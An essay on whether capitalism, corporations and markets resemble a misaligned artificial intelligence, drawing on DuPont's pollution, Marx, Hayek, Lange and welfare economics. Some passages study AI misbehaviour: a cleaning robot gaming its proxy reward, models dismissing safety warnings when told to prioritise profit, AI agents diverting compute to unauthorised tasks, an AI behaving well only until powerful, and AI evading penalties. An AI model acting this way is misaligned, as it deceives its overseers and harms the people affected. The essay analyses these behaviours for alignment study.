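# Capitalism as a form of artificial intelligence, and what the comparison implies for AI alignment

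## The claim, its versions and the terms it uses

Novelists, economists, philosophers and AI researchers have described capitalism as a form of artificial intelligence. They claim that corporations, markets or the economic system as a whole already behave like an AI that pursues the wrong goal, though they draw very different lessons from this. The comparison bears on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers, or people at large, want. Companies have existed for centuries, much longer than capable AI, so if the two are alike in the relevant respects, the record of companies is evidence about AI.

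One example is the chemical company DuPont, which from 1951 to 2013 released PFOA, a toxic chemical it needed for making Teflon, into the air, ground and drinking water around its West Virginia plant. In 1984 DuPont's executives learned that PFOA had reached the local tap water. They met to decide whether to stop using it, keep using it while paying to cut emissions, or keep using it and pay nothing. They chose the last option and more than doubled production. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses thousands of internal documents to reconstruct how the choice looked from inside the company. It estimates the profits at stake at about $1.1 billion in 1984 dollars. Its deliberately low estimate of the health costs, which covers six diseases among the 70,000 people in the most exposed water districts, is $369 million. An incinerator to limit the emissions would have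 cost $1 million upfront. On these figures, Teflon was worth making, but society lost out because DuPont did not install the incinerator.

A company that counts only its own money will pollute whenever pS < C, where C is the cost of cutting emissions, S is the present value of the penalty it would eventually pay if caught, and p is the chance of that happening. The neighbours' health is not a term in the inequality, so damage to it can influence the decision only through S, and only if somebody detects the harm, proves it and collects. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, because it falls on people outside a transaction and so does not enter the price. Shapira and Zingales calculate that even executives who foresaw a billion-dollar penalty could still have found pollution worthwhile if they put the chance of punishment below 19%, and the two find it hard to imagine that anyone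 at DuPont put it higher. The documents do not show that anyone set out to hurt the neighbours.

A proxy objective is a measurable target that stands in for what a designer really wants. For example, the designer of a cleaning robot might want a clean house but have no direct way to measure that, and so reward the robot for every minute in which its camera detects no dirt. The robot could then earn its reward by parking itself in front of a blank wall. Profit is also a proxy objective if the point of having companies is to make people better off. Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* raised the possibility that the pursuit of profit had long been "proximate to improving the lot of humans but not identical to it".

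Both sides of the comparison are present when a company uses a language model to do its work. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports that models dismissed safety concerns more often when one sentence named profitability as the primary objective, even with no instruction to discount risk. Mild phrases such as "sound business judgment" had the same effect, but only in borderline cases. The paper argues that the result matters even if the models were just following instructions, because firms will write "maximize shareholder value" into such instructions without intending or endorsing the loss of safety warnings.

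The terms "optimiser" and "agent" are easy to confuse. An optimiser is any system or process whose results score higher on some measure than chance would produce. It doesn't need intentions, so natural selection is an optimiser. An agent represents the world, has goals and chooses actions to reach them. A competent agent is an optimiser, but so are many systems and processes that are not agents.

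The paperclip maximiser is the most famous imaginary agent in this debate, and people who compare companies to AI often cite it. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom then imagined one whose well-meaning programmers mistakenly gave it the top goal of manufacturing paperclips. It converts first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. In the same paper, he rejected at least the strongest form of the comparison with companies, writing that corporations are not superintelligences because they lack the integration of a single intellect and do worse than individual humans in many fields.

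### Three things that people call an AI

Some versions of the claim treat a single corporation as the AI, which is only interesting if the corporation is an agent. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Christian List, gives three conditions for agency: states that represent how things are, states that represent how the entity would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. DuPont's water samples, profit forecast and meeting in 1984 fit these conditions fairly well. Some of its departments favoured halting production, but on List's account a group can disagree internally and still be an agent, as long as an observer needs the group's goals to explain what it does. Pedestrians on a street don't meet the conditions, and neither do workers on strike, who act together but remain separate agents.

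Others who call capitalism an artificial intelligence mean the price system. It has no decision-making body, and it is hard to say what its beliefs or desires would be, so agency looks like the wrong standard. To qualify, it would have to be an optimiser that takes in information about wants and scarcity and produces an allocation of goods that beats chance on some measure that one can name. Enthusiasts tend to skip the difficult step of naming the measure. In *Aligned Economic Systems*, Owocki and Schmachtenberger call the global financial system a misaligned superintelligence and add "This is not metaphor", because they think prices and account books together form a world computer. Even if they do, a general-purpose computer has no goal until someone gives it a program, so it doesn't yet follow that the system is misaligned.

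The third candidate is capitalism as a whole, meaning firms, markets and the competition that decides which firms last. This version of the claim depends on selection pressure, the tendency of competition to spread whatever helps a firm survive and grow, whether or not anyone chose it. For it to hold, the system would have to move in a consistent direction even when most of the people in it would prefer another. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a pressure of this type, in which competition pushes decision-makers to replace people with machines, and those who go along eventually displace those who resist.

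Evidence about one of these subjects does not automatically count for the others. The DuPont documents are evidence about one firm, and they do not show that the whole economy drifts towards poisoned water. An admirer of the price system could fairly reply that the harm in West Virginia had no price.

A related claim is that AI is worse because companies build it under capitalist pressure. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) recommends addressing the social side of AI with separate reforms, including stronger antitrust enforcement, higher taxes on profits and charges for environmental costs. A reader can accept both the claim and the reforms while denying that capitalism is itself an AI.

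### Four ways of meaning it

List means the claim literally, at least for organisations. He suggests that group agency is a special case of artificial intelligence, since a corporation is a non-biological, goal-directed agent that people have made. Whether corporations are agents is controversial, because "Microsoft intends to increase profits" might be shorthand for what its managers intend. List replies that the best social science cannot explain what firms do without ascribing goals to them. He argues that we provisionally accept as real whatever our best explanations require, as we do with gravity. The argument is reasonable, but classing corporations as AI doesn't show whether they are dangerous, since List's own examples of AI include navigation devices and sophisticated vending machines.

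A claim of shared mechanism says less about what corporations are and more about why they go wrong. On this reading a company and an AI may be quite different kinds of thing, and one process still produces the same failure in both. LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, set the two side by side: each seeks to maximise a reward under constraints, and in each case the people who specify the reward cannot write down everything they care about. (They go on to argue that broad principles may govern companies better than precise rules.)

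One can also treat a company as a profit-seeking agent simply because doing so predicts its behavior correctly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance, and also held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an agent by definition. Such a model is judged by its predictions. Under conventional theories of deterrence, a large, reputation-conscious firm like DuPont is among the least likely to commit serious misconduct, and the inequality pS < C alone predicts its conduct better. But this is a single case, which Shapira and Zingales chose because it was hard for those theories to explain. They make no claim about how common such decisions are.

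Finally, the claim can be a figure of speech, as in Quiet Babylon's question about whether capitalism has "gone feral". The image may be apt, and it may lead people to look at something they had ignored, but it gives no reason to expect anything in particular of an AI.

### What makes an argument from analogy strong

Drawing conclusions about AI from corporations is a form of argument by analogy. The two share certain features and corporations have a further feature, so AI plausibly has it too. Counting similarities is a poor way to judge such arguments, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example. The relation "has the same colour as", among swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but nobody would infer from the shared rules that congruent line segments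 do too.

The philosopher Paul Bartha proposes two conditions instead. First, in the familiar case, the shared features must be clearly connected to the further feature being inferred. Second, there must be no critical difference, meaning nothing known about the new case that would break that connection. Mary Hesse had earlier wanted the connection to be causal. The encyclopedia calls this too strict as a general rule, since Benjamin Franklin had only a long list of properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, yet had good grounds for expecting pointed rods to attract lightning. The stricter condition seems fair for companies and AI, because a causal explanation is available. Hesse illustrates a critical difference with heat conduction and fluid flow. Fluid flow was a useful guide to heat conduction, but conservation is central to the theory of fluids, and heat turned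 out not to be conserved.

In the DuPont case, the shared feature is the pursuit of a measured quantity that omits something people care about, and the further feature is damage to the thing omitted. The inequality connects the two. It does not depend on human psychology and would hold for any system that maximised a sum that left out the neighbours' health, so this part of the comparison carries over well.

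How much damage to expect depends on how fast the system acts, how clever it is and whether it needs the cooperation of employees who might refuse. An AI could differ from a company on each of these points. Whether a difference is critical depends on the conclusion one wants to draw.

### Three rival conclusions

Some people conclude that corporations, or capitalism, are the real danger. In Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), Nick Couldry calls capitalism the disease and reckless AI development a symptom. He thinks that powerful computation will inevitably conflict profoundly with human goals when it serves almost nothing but profit, national competition and efficiency. His argument concerns who builds AI and why, so it does not strictly require that a firm resemble an AI. If he is right, AI is no safer, because a badly aligned economy is producing badly aligned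 machines and both problems need solving.

Others argue that corporations have turned out tolerable, so AI probably will too. Katja Grace gives a careful version of this argument in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She takes the standard argument for extinction by AI and replaces "AI" with "corporation". Corporations are goal-directed, and their goals differ from humanity's, which the argument treats as ruinous even when the differences are small. They also have more power and ability than individuals, so they should end up in control of the future. Each step sounds about as good as the original, yet few people think corporations will exterminate us. Grace anticipates the reply that corporations consist of humans, or lack the intelligence or coherence to do it. She answers that the argument about AI should then mention these conditions and show that AI differs from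 corporations in these ways.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. The superintelligence it describes would substantially surpass humans in every capacity, including military ones, and no company comes near that. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* disputes the choice of corporations as the example, arguing that the most powerful human organisations are states such as the USA and China, so the largest risks should come from them.

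Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, reaches a hopeful conclusion by a different argument, based on the economics of predatory rulers. If people can flee to a rival superintelligence, competition limits how much each one takes from them. If they cannot, a monopolist still has an interest in keeping its subjects productive. The weak point is the assumption that a superintelligence would benefit from human work. Kulveit and colleagues hold that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed human participation, and that AI may end that need.

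The remaining conclusion is that we can learn how to restrain AI from how we restrain corporations. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a corporate legal form for AI agents, the "A-corp", so that authorities can monitor and confiscate their resources and, if necessary, dissolve the entity. The worry is that this gives resources to an AI that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. The paper argues that such an AI would gather resources anyway, but less visibly.

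DuPont is a discouraging precedent because lawsuits, regulators and reputation all failed. Significant penalties began in 2017, thirty-three years after the 1984 meeting, and Shapira and Zingales estimate that a billion dollars in 2017 was worth only $100 million at the time of the decision. Regulators relied on chemical companies to report damaging facts about their own products. Anyone who wants to use corporate law as a model for AI has to explain how the authorities would find out about harm in time.

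Market prices might help restrain misaligned AI agents. Gabor Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents can divert computing power to an unauthorised task. The more they divert, the more the remaining useful computing earns at the margin, which discourages further diversion. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss common to all humans. That risk reduces the return on honest production more than it reduces the agent's reward for diverting, so the restraint weakens as the risk grows. Pinter asked frontier AI models to estimate realistic magnitudes, and their central estimates imply fairly little diversion for now.

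## Artificial persons, self-expanding capital and prices as a computer (1651–1967)

The idea that people build powerful artificial beings out of themselves is much older than computing. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that life is only a motion of limbs that begins from some part inside, so a watch that moves itself by springs and wheels has an artificial life. People can go further and imitate a human being, he wrote, by building the state, "an artificial man, though of greater stature and strength than the natural", for their own protection and defence. Sovereignty is its artificial soul, which gives life and motion to the whole body.

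*The Handover*, by the political theorist David Runciman (2023), starts from this image and argues that states and corporations are artificial agents that people built centuries before they built computers. (Runciman had already presented the comparison to machine-learning researchers in a 2017 talk, *States, corporations, thinking machines*.) These agents act on a scale that no individual can match, and they keep working when the people in them change. Ancient Rome and the Catholic Church were also powerful organisations, but Runciman thinks the modern kind is more like a machine because people can copy it. Denmark and South Korea are both prosperous despite having little else in common, which suggests to him that some blueprint works in both places. He calls the growth in wealth and life expectancy of the past two centuries the "First Singularity", after the transformation that futurists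 expect from AI. He grants that people also credit science, industry, capitalism and luck for this growth, and claims only that states and corporations made it easier.

Runciman decides against calling the Leviathan an AI. The historian George Dyson had read Hobbes as describing a diffuse artificial organism that works rather like a brain. But Hobbes never attributed intelligence to the state, and he thought groups were usually stupider than their members, since crowds riot and parliaments encourage posturing. He preferred monarchy, even though the monarch might be a fool, because he wanted a machine that would run no matter who was in charge. Runciman concludes that the state's special power is "superagency", meaning that it can do more than a person without being any cleverer. This fits Bostrom's objection that corporations are not superintelligences. The critic Blake Smith misses this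 distinction between agency and intelligence in his review of the book. He says Runciman describes the state and the corporation as two earlier "artificial intelligences", and adds that they will be our best means of restraining the new ones.

An agent, according to List, must be able to represent the world. Hobbes's state can do this only through the minds of the people who run it.

### Capital as an automatic subject

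Hobbes's artificial man has the purpose its makers gave it, but in *Capital Volume One* (1867) Karl Marx described a process with a direction of its own. When a peasant sells corn for £3 and spends the £3 on clothes, Marx writes this as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity. The process ends when the peasant has the clothes, because the aim was to wear them. A merchant buys in order to sell, which gives M–C–M. That would be absurd if the merchant only got the same sum back, since one £100 is as good as another and keeping it is safer. So the full formula is M–C–M′, where M′ = M + ΔM. In Marx's example, the merchant buys 2,000 lb of cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. Marx calls the extra £10 surplus-value.

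The peasant's need for clothes limits the first circuit, but nothing comparable limits the second. The £110 is a finite sum, just as the £100 was, so any reason to increase the £100 is also a reason to increase the £110. If the merchant spends the money or locks it away, it stops being capital. If he reinvests all of it and makes ten per cent each time, he has about £1,083 after twenty-five rounds and the same reason to reinvest again. Marx credits Aristotle with a similar distinction between managing a household, which needs only so many useful things, and the art of making money, which has no such limit.

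Marx introduces the owner only at this point. The expansion of value, he writes, becomes the owner's "subjective aim", and insofar as it is his only motive he is "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will". He wants endless wealth, not the cotton or the profit on any single sale. Marx compares him to a miser, who wants the same thing but tries to get it by keeping money out of circulation, while the capitalist more sensibly keeps putting it back in. Value passes from money into goods and back without being lost, and grows in the process. Some English translations call it an "automatic subject" here, and another gives it "an automatically active character".

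In Marx's account, the owner supplies the consciousness and the will that money lacks. Marx is defining a role, not claiming that merchants are greedy by nature. A person functions as a capitalist only to the extent that accumulation is the motive, and no law of economics prevents a merchant from making £110 and retiring to the country. But the argument does establish that the target of accumulation can never be fully met. The paperclip maximiser has the same kind of target, although Bostrom's machine would do its own planning, while capital needs people to do it.

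The formula also doesn't explain why owners as a group would keep reinvesting when some of them would rather stop. Competition could explain it, if the merchants who reinvest end up with most of the trade, but that claim needs its own evidence. The philosopher Nick Land later built on Marx's picture of capital as something that moves itself.

### The calculation debate and the price of tin

In about 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist economy could not make rational decisions about production, because without market prices planners would have no common unit for comparing costs. The Polish economist Oskar Lange, who took the other side, recounted the dispute in *The Computer and the Market* (1967). Before Mises wrote, Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had shown that a system of simultaneous equations could describe equilibrium in a socialist economy, and that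 solving it would give the missing prices. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins replied that nobody could solve thousands of equations in practice.

Lange's answer in the 1930s was that planners need not solve them directly. They could announce any set of prices, raise the price of whatever ran short and lower the price of whatever piled up. Léon Walras had described the same groping process in markets and called it *tâtonnement*. For a single good one can write it as

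p_new = p + k(D − S),

where p is the price, D the amount that buyers want at that price, S the amount that sellers offer, and k sets how strongly the price reacts. Suppose buyers want 100 − 2p tonnes and sellers offer 3p. The two are equal at a price of 20. If the planners start at 10, buyers want 80 tonnes and sellers offer 30. With k = 0.1, the price moves to 15, then 17.5, then 18.75, and closes in on 20. With k = 0.4 it jumps to 30, falls back to 10 and repeats this forever, and with any larger k it misses by more each time. So the method can fail even in a market this simple. Lange admitted later that his original essay had taken it for granted that prices would settle.

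Hayek (1945) now argued, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, that the main difficulty was getting the data, because nobody has all of it. Much of the knowledge that matters in an economy is of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper, for example, knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows about opportunities that will be gone in a week. A central office would lose this knowledge because it would have to work from statistics, which are made by lumping together things that differ in location or quality.

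Hayek used tin to show how a market gets around this. Someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply disappears. The few people who know about it directly bid for tin or redirect what they have. The price rises, which gives other users a reason to economise even if they don't know where tin is needed more urgently or why. Some of them switch to substitutes, which makes the substitutes scarcer, so the people who use those look for substitutes too. Makers of tin goods also adjust. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, although perhaps only a handful know why. No one sees the whole market, but people's partial views overlap enough to pass the information along.

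Users of tin respond in the same way to either cause, and Hayek thought this very significant. The price leaves out everything about the event except the one fact they have to act on. He compared producers to an engineer who watches a few dials, and said it was "more than a metaphor" to call the price system a system of telecommunications. He thought the system worked imperfectly but that people still "move in the right direction", which he found remarkable in a mechanism that nobody designed.

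The example is persuasive for tin, which has owners and a price. It is less useful for a harm like DuPont's, because people in West Virginia had no transaction through which to tell the buyers of Teflon what they knew about their sick neighbours. A price also doesn't show why it rose, so users will cut back in the same way if tin is dear because a few dealers are hoarding it. And the example shows only the direction of adjustment, not whether the adjustments add up to a good allocation, or by what measure. Economists took up those questions from 1951 with the welfare theorems.

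### Lange's reply from the computer age

By the 1960s Lange thought the old objection no longer held. If he were rewriting his essay, he said, his answer to Hayek and Robbins would be "so what's the trouble?", because an electronic computer could solve the equations in under a second. He described the market as "a computing device of the preelectronic age", and he meant this fairly literally. An engineer could build an analogue machine that imitated the market's trial and error, and one could equally well regard the market as imitating the machine. In both, feedback keeps shrinking the gap between demand and supply. The difference that interested Lange was that the market computed through a social process instead of a physical one.

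He then compared the two as pieces of equipment. The computer is faster, and its designers can make sure that its iterations converge. A market makes its errors in the real economy, where they show up as business cycles. Each price change also makes some people richer and others poorer, and the losers may resist it. But he would keep the market for economic problems with too many goods or too awkward a set of equations for any computer. Socialist countries already distributed consumer goods through markets, so he saw no point in replacing them there. He also wanted actual sales to confirm the computer's forecasts.

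He thought the market inadequate for long-term investment under both capitalism and socialism, because today's prices reflect today's conditions and large investments change those conditions. For example, people did not want television sets until there was a television industry. He wanted planners to choose an objective function, a quantity to maximise, such as the growth of national income over some period. Given the constraints, a computer could then work out shadow prices. The shadow price of a resource is the amount by which the objective would rise with one more unit of it. If V is the best attainable value of the objective and b is the amount of steel available, the shadow price of steel is ∂V/∂b.

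Hayek accepted this logic. He had written that even a single mind with all the facts would need to attach a numerical index to each scarce resource. But Lange was answering the 1930s objection about the number of equations, and his essay does not address the objection of 1945. A computer can solve the system in a second only after someone has entered what every factory could produce and what every household would give up for what. Lange's older trial-and-error scheme handles this problem somewhat better than his computer, because shortages reveal some of the information without anyone reporting it.

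The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli (2023), in *The Eye of the Master*, thinks technology has since weakened Hayek's case, because data centres can now trace social behaviour in real time. This is a fair point about knowledge that leaves a record, such as purchases and journeys. It applies less to the shipper with the half-empty steamer, whose knowledge leaves no record until someone lets him act on it. Pasquinelli also likens Lange's market to the training of a neural network, since both make repeated small corrections. They are alike in this way, but training produces a network that can handle new cases, while Lange's market finds one set of prices and has to repeat the trial and error when conditions change.

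### Organisations as machines, and the market as a brain

Lange's talk of feedback and servo-mechanisms belonged to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener, the mathematician who named the field, worried about organisations as well as computers. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) protested against forms of organisation in which all orders come from above and none return, an ideal he attributed to fascists and to strong men in business and government. In 1947 he had written that he had only "a very slight hope" that the new science would do more good through better understanding than harm through concentrating power.

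Norbert Wiener recalled the fairy tales in which someone gets three wishes and comes to regret them. He applied the lesson equally to machines of metal and to "machines of flesh and blood", by which he meant bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations. Neither kind will give us the right answers if we ask the wrong questions. Alignment researchers now say something close to this about proxy objectives. The warning applies even if an organisation has no goals of its own, because an obedient bureaucracy is dangerous when its instructions are bad. Wiener's two complaints are also connected, since people at the top can't learn that they asked for the wrong thing if no message travels back up.

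Hayek's economics seems to have a more direct link to modern AI. In *The Sensory Order* (1952), Hayek proposed that the brain is an instrument of classification, which puts things in the same class if they produce the same effect in the nervous system. He illustrated this with a simplified telephone exchange in which several incoming wires ring the same bell, so a signal on any of them counts as the same kind of event. Six years later, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, which New Left Review's *Unlearning Machines* identifies as the earliest direct ancestor of today's machine learning. Pasquinelli, who emphasizes this connection, holds that a competitive market "gave form to Hayek's neural networks", and that Hayek in turn used his theory of mind to make his politics look natural.

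Rosenblatt (1958) makes the link in *The Perceptron* but gives it less weight. He writes that the most suggestive work for his own theory is "that of Hebb and Hayek" (Donald Hebb was a neuropsychologist). In the same passage he places both in a group of brain theorists whose analysis was "far from rigorous", and he names W. R. Ashby and A. M. Uttley as further sources of his assumptions. Near the end he thanks Hebb again, as a source of inspiration, but doesn't mention Hayek. The only work by Hayek that he cites is *The Sensory Order*, and he doesn't discuss Hayek's economics.

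Rosenblatt took from this group the ideas that nerve connections start out largely random, that activity changes them, and that similar stimuli come to activate the same cells. In his perceptron, sensory units feed randomly chosen association units, each of which fires if its incoming signals reach a threshold. Units that fire gain in strength, so the same picture is more likely to produce the same response next time. In some versions, active cells gain at the expense of inactive ones, which Rosenblatt described as competition for "metabolic materials", a biological idea rather than a market one. Rosenblatt (1962) insisted that the perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model".

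Pasquinelli's own evidence is also mixed. He argues that Hayek took the idea of dispersed knowledge from neurology, having worked in 1920 in the Zurich laboratory of Constantin von Monakow, who believed that mental functions are spread across the whole brain. If so, the market theory came from the brain theory, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a market shaped the neural networks. In support of that claim, Pasquinelli quotes a 1977 remark in which Hayek compared the flow of nerve impulses to a stock of capital. But Hayek presented this only as a comparison he liked, twenty-five years after the book. *The Future will not be Calculated* more cautiously treats Hayek, Hebb and Rosenblatt as symptoms of a wider change in ideas about reason and decision-making, which seems about right. Hayek saw order without a central overseer in both brains and markets, and his theory of the brain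 helped an early builder of neural networks. It doesn't follow that a market is a neural network, or that a neural network inherits anything from capitalism.

### Purpose and steering

Despite their different politics, Marx and Hayek both describe a process that nobody designed, in which people respond to sums of money and bring about results they did not intend. They disagree about what profit is. For Hayek, a tin smelter's profit shows what other people want, and all the purposes in the system belong to those people. In Marx's chapter, profit is the aim, and satisfying other people's wants is a means to it.

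If profit is mainly a signal, then the signal left out DuPont's pollution, and a charge on emissions would include it. If profit is the aim, a firm that faces such a charge can cut its emissions, but it will also look for ways to lower p or S in the inequality pS < C, by avoiding detection or getting the charge reduced. One firm may do both, so the DuPont case alone doesn't show which description is better.

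Hobbes, Marx and Hayek also disagreed about whether anyone can steer the system. Hobbes thought a sovereign could, even a stupid one. In Marx's account, an individual owner can only quit, because an owner who stops pursuing expansion stops being a capitalist. Hayek thought central direction would throw away the knowledge that makes the system useful. But he also wrote that the problem is to find inducements that lead people to "do the desirable things" without orders. Somebody still has to decide which things are desirable and notice when the inducements are producing something else.

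Lange was the most confident of them, because planners could write the purpose down. His example was the growth of national income, but that is a proxy objective, and income can grow while a factory poisons a river. Wiener's warning about wishes applies to Lange's planners as much as to any board of directors.

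## What a market computes and what it maximises (1951–2013)

Hayek's tin example left open whether many small adjustments add up to a good allocation, and by what measure. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu each published general answers, now called the welfare theorems. Both economists used a modest standard named after Vilfredo Pareto, by which an allocation is Pareto efficient if nobody could gain without somebody else losing.

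The first welfare theorem states that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which everyone buys the best bundle they can afford, firms maximise profit, and demand for each good equals supply. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) sets out the theorem's assumptions: everything that matters to people has a market and a price, no buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices, people have settled preferences and would always like a little more of something, and nobody affects anybody else except through trade.

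The proof considers any alternative that would make one person better off and nobody worse off. At the equilibrium prices, that person's new bundle of goods must cost more than her old one, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, or they could have bought it and spent the change on something extra. The new bundles therefore cost more in total than the old ones. But firms were already producing the most valuable output they could at those prices, so the economy cannot supply the alternative.

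The proof holds for any distribution of ownership. If one person owned everything, the result would still be Pareto efficient, because nobody else could gain unless the owner lost. Pareto efficiency also doesn't rank one efficient allocation above another, so the theorem rules out waste but doesn't identify anything the market maximises.

### Weights that follow wealth

The Japanese economist Takashi Negishi supplied a candidate in 1960. He proved that, under standard assumptions about tastes, a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities,

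W = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ.

Lang (2025) explains in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* that each person's weight α is inversely proportional to their marginal utility of consumption, the extra satisfaction they would get from one more pound's worth of goods. A rich person would get little satisfaction from the extra pound's worth and so has a large weight.

In a simple example, two people have the same utility function, u = ln x, where x is the share of all goods that a person consumes. One owns 90% of everything and the other owns 10%. Their tastes are identical, so they have no reason to trade, and the market leaves the division at 90 to 10. This division maximises the sum of their utilities when each person's utility is weighted by the inverse of their marginal utility. The marginal utility of ln x is 1/x, so the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. If x is now the richer person's share,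 the weighted sum is 0.9 ln x + 0.1 ln(1 − x), which is highest where 0.9/x = 0.1/(1 − x), so x = 0.9. On this measure the market's division scores −0.33 and an even split scores −0.69. If both people counted equally, the even split would score higher, at −1.39 against −2.41.

Lang compares Negishi's weights, which several well-known economic models of climate change use, to "one dollar, one vote". Lang recalculated the best worldwide carbon price in one of these models, RICE, counting every person's welfare equally, and the price for 2025 was about 15% higher. When rich and poor countries could have different carbon prices, total emissions were 21% lower with equal weights than with Negishi's. The worldwide price is higher mainly because Africa, which has little weight in the usual calculation, suffers the most from additional emissions and has the fastest-growing population. Equal weights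 do not always favour stricter policy, because the result depends on where the damage and the costs of cutting emissions fall.

The weights in Negishi's theorem come out of the equilibrium itself, and nobody in the market chooses them. Maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities is also a weak property, because in a well-behaved economy every Pareto-efficient allocation maximises some such sum. The weights can also change while everyone's property stays the same. Suppose one person owns all the wheat and another owns all the steel, and both have the same logarithmic tastes and spend half their income on each good. Each then has a weight of 0.5. If both come to prefer spending 70% on steel, the steel owner receives 70% of all income and her weight rises to 0.7, so the market now maximises a different weighted sum.

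If an extra pound is worth the same to everyone, the market counts everybody equally and maximises the plain sum of their benefits. *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) explains this result and warns that it does not hold for competitive equilibria in general. Economists studying a single product often assume that an extra pound is worth the same to everyone, because this lets them add up gains and losses in pounds.

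### The missing term

Pollution breaks the assumption that people affect one another only through trade. Consider a product for which buyers are willing to pay P = 100 − Q for the Qth unit. Each unit costs 20 to make and does damage worth 30 to people who neither make it nor buy it. In a competitive market, firms expand until the last buyer will only just cover their costs, so 100 − Q = 20 and they make 80 units. But the last unit worth making is the one whose buyer would pay for the damage as well, so 100 − Q = 50 and the best output is 50 units. The total value of Q units to buyers is 100Q − Q²/2, which gives these results:

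| | Market output (80 units) | Best output (50 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Value to buyers | 4,800 | 3,750 |
| Cost of production | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| Gain to buyers and firms | 3,200 | 2,750 |
| Damage to outsiders | 2,400 | 1,500 |
| Net benefit | 800 | 1,250 |

Competition maximises the third row, V − 20Q, where V is the value to buyers and Q is the number of units. The right formula is V − 20Q − 30Q, which also subtracts the damage of 30 per unit. The size of the damage makes no difference to what firms do. If it were 45 per unit, they would still make 80 units, and the net benefit would be −400, which is worse than making none.

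A tax of 30 per unit puts the term back. It raises firms' cost to 50 per unit, so they make 50 units and the gap of 450 closes. A tax of only 10 would cut output to 70 and raise the net benefit to 1,050, which is more than half of the improvement for a third of the tax. A tax of 60 would cut output to 20 and leave the net benefit at 800, the same as with no tax. The authorities can therefore do some good with a rough estimate of the damage, but they do need one, and they can't get it from prices because the people who suffer the damage aren't selling anything. In DuPont's case, the regulators relied on the company for that information.

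If the comparison with AI holds here, it suggests that a rough penalty for a neglected harm is worth adding to an AI's objective even when nobody can measure the harm exactly, and that too large a penalty can be as bad as none. But the example assumes that firms can respond to the tax only by producing less. Some firms could instead hide their output or get the rate lowered, and a capable AI might find similar ways around a penalty.

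### An economy need not behave like one person

For a single product, what the market maximises is fairly clear once every term is included. For a whole economy it is harder to identify, because there may be no fixed function that the market keeps maximising as prices change. An observer can test whether a person has fixed goals by checking that her choices are consistent. If she picks one basket of goods when she could have afforded a second, she should not pick the second at other prices while she can still afford the first.

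Two people with identical logarithmic tastes pass this test as a pair. Their combined purchases are the same however they divide their property between them, so an observer who saw only the totals could take them for one person. People with different tastes may fail the test. For example, a rise in the price of wheat makes farmers richer, so total purchases shift toward whatever farmers like, even though nobody's tastes have changed.

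Between 1972 and 1974 Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu showed that the theory guarantees little consistency in excess demand, the amount of each good that people want to buy at given prices minus the amount on offer. Apart from technicalities at prices close to zero, a set of ordinary utility-maximising consumers can produce any excess demand that is a continuous function of relative prices, as long as the shortages and surpluses cancel out when added up in money. So even if each person has stable goals, that does not guarantee that the economy has a stable goal of its own. An actual economy could still behave consistently if people's tastes and incomes were similar enough, since the theorem only concerns what the usual assumptions allow.

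*Second-Order, Dissipative Tâtonnement* (2011) notes that this theorem alone also doesn't settle whether prices reach an equilibrium, because that depends on how they move. Earlier results on that question were discouraging.

### Prices that go round in circles

Lange had at first assumed that prices would settle. In *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, Scarf (1960) constructed economies whose prices never settle. *Towards the global* works through one with three people and three goods. Each person owns the whole supply of one good and wants that good and one other in equal amounts, like left and right shoes. Person 1 owns good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2, person 2 owns good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3, and person 3 owns good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1. The market is in equilibrium only when all three prices are equal.

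Suppose each price rises in proportion to the shortage of that good and falls in proportion to the surplus, and that good 1 starts at a price of 2 and the other two at 1. The owner of good 1 is rich and bids up good 2. This enriches the owner of good 2, who bids up good 3, whose owner then bids up good 1. The high price cycles through the three goods forever.

The reason is that the sum p₁² + p₂² + p₃² and the product p₁p₂p₃ stay constant, at 6 and 2 for these starting prices. Three equal prices whose squares add up to 6 would each be √2, and their product would be about 2.83 rather than 2, so the prices can never become equal. *Tractable General Equilibrium* (2025) recounts that when prices move in separate steps, as Lange imagined, they even spiral away from equilibrium.

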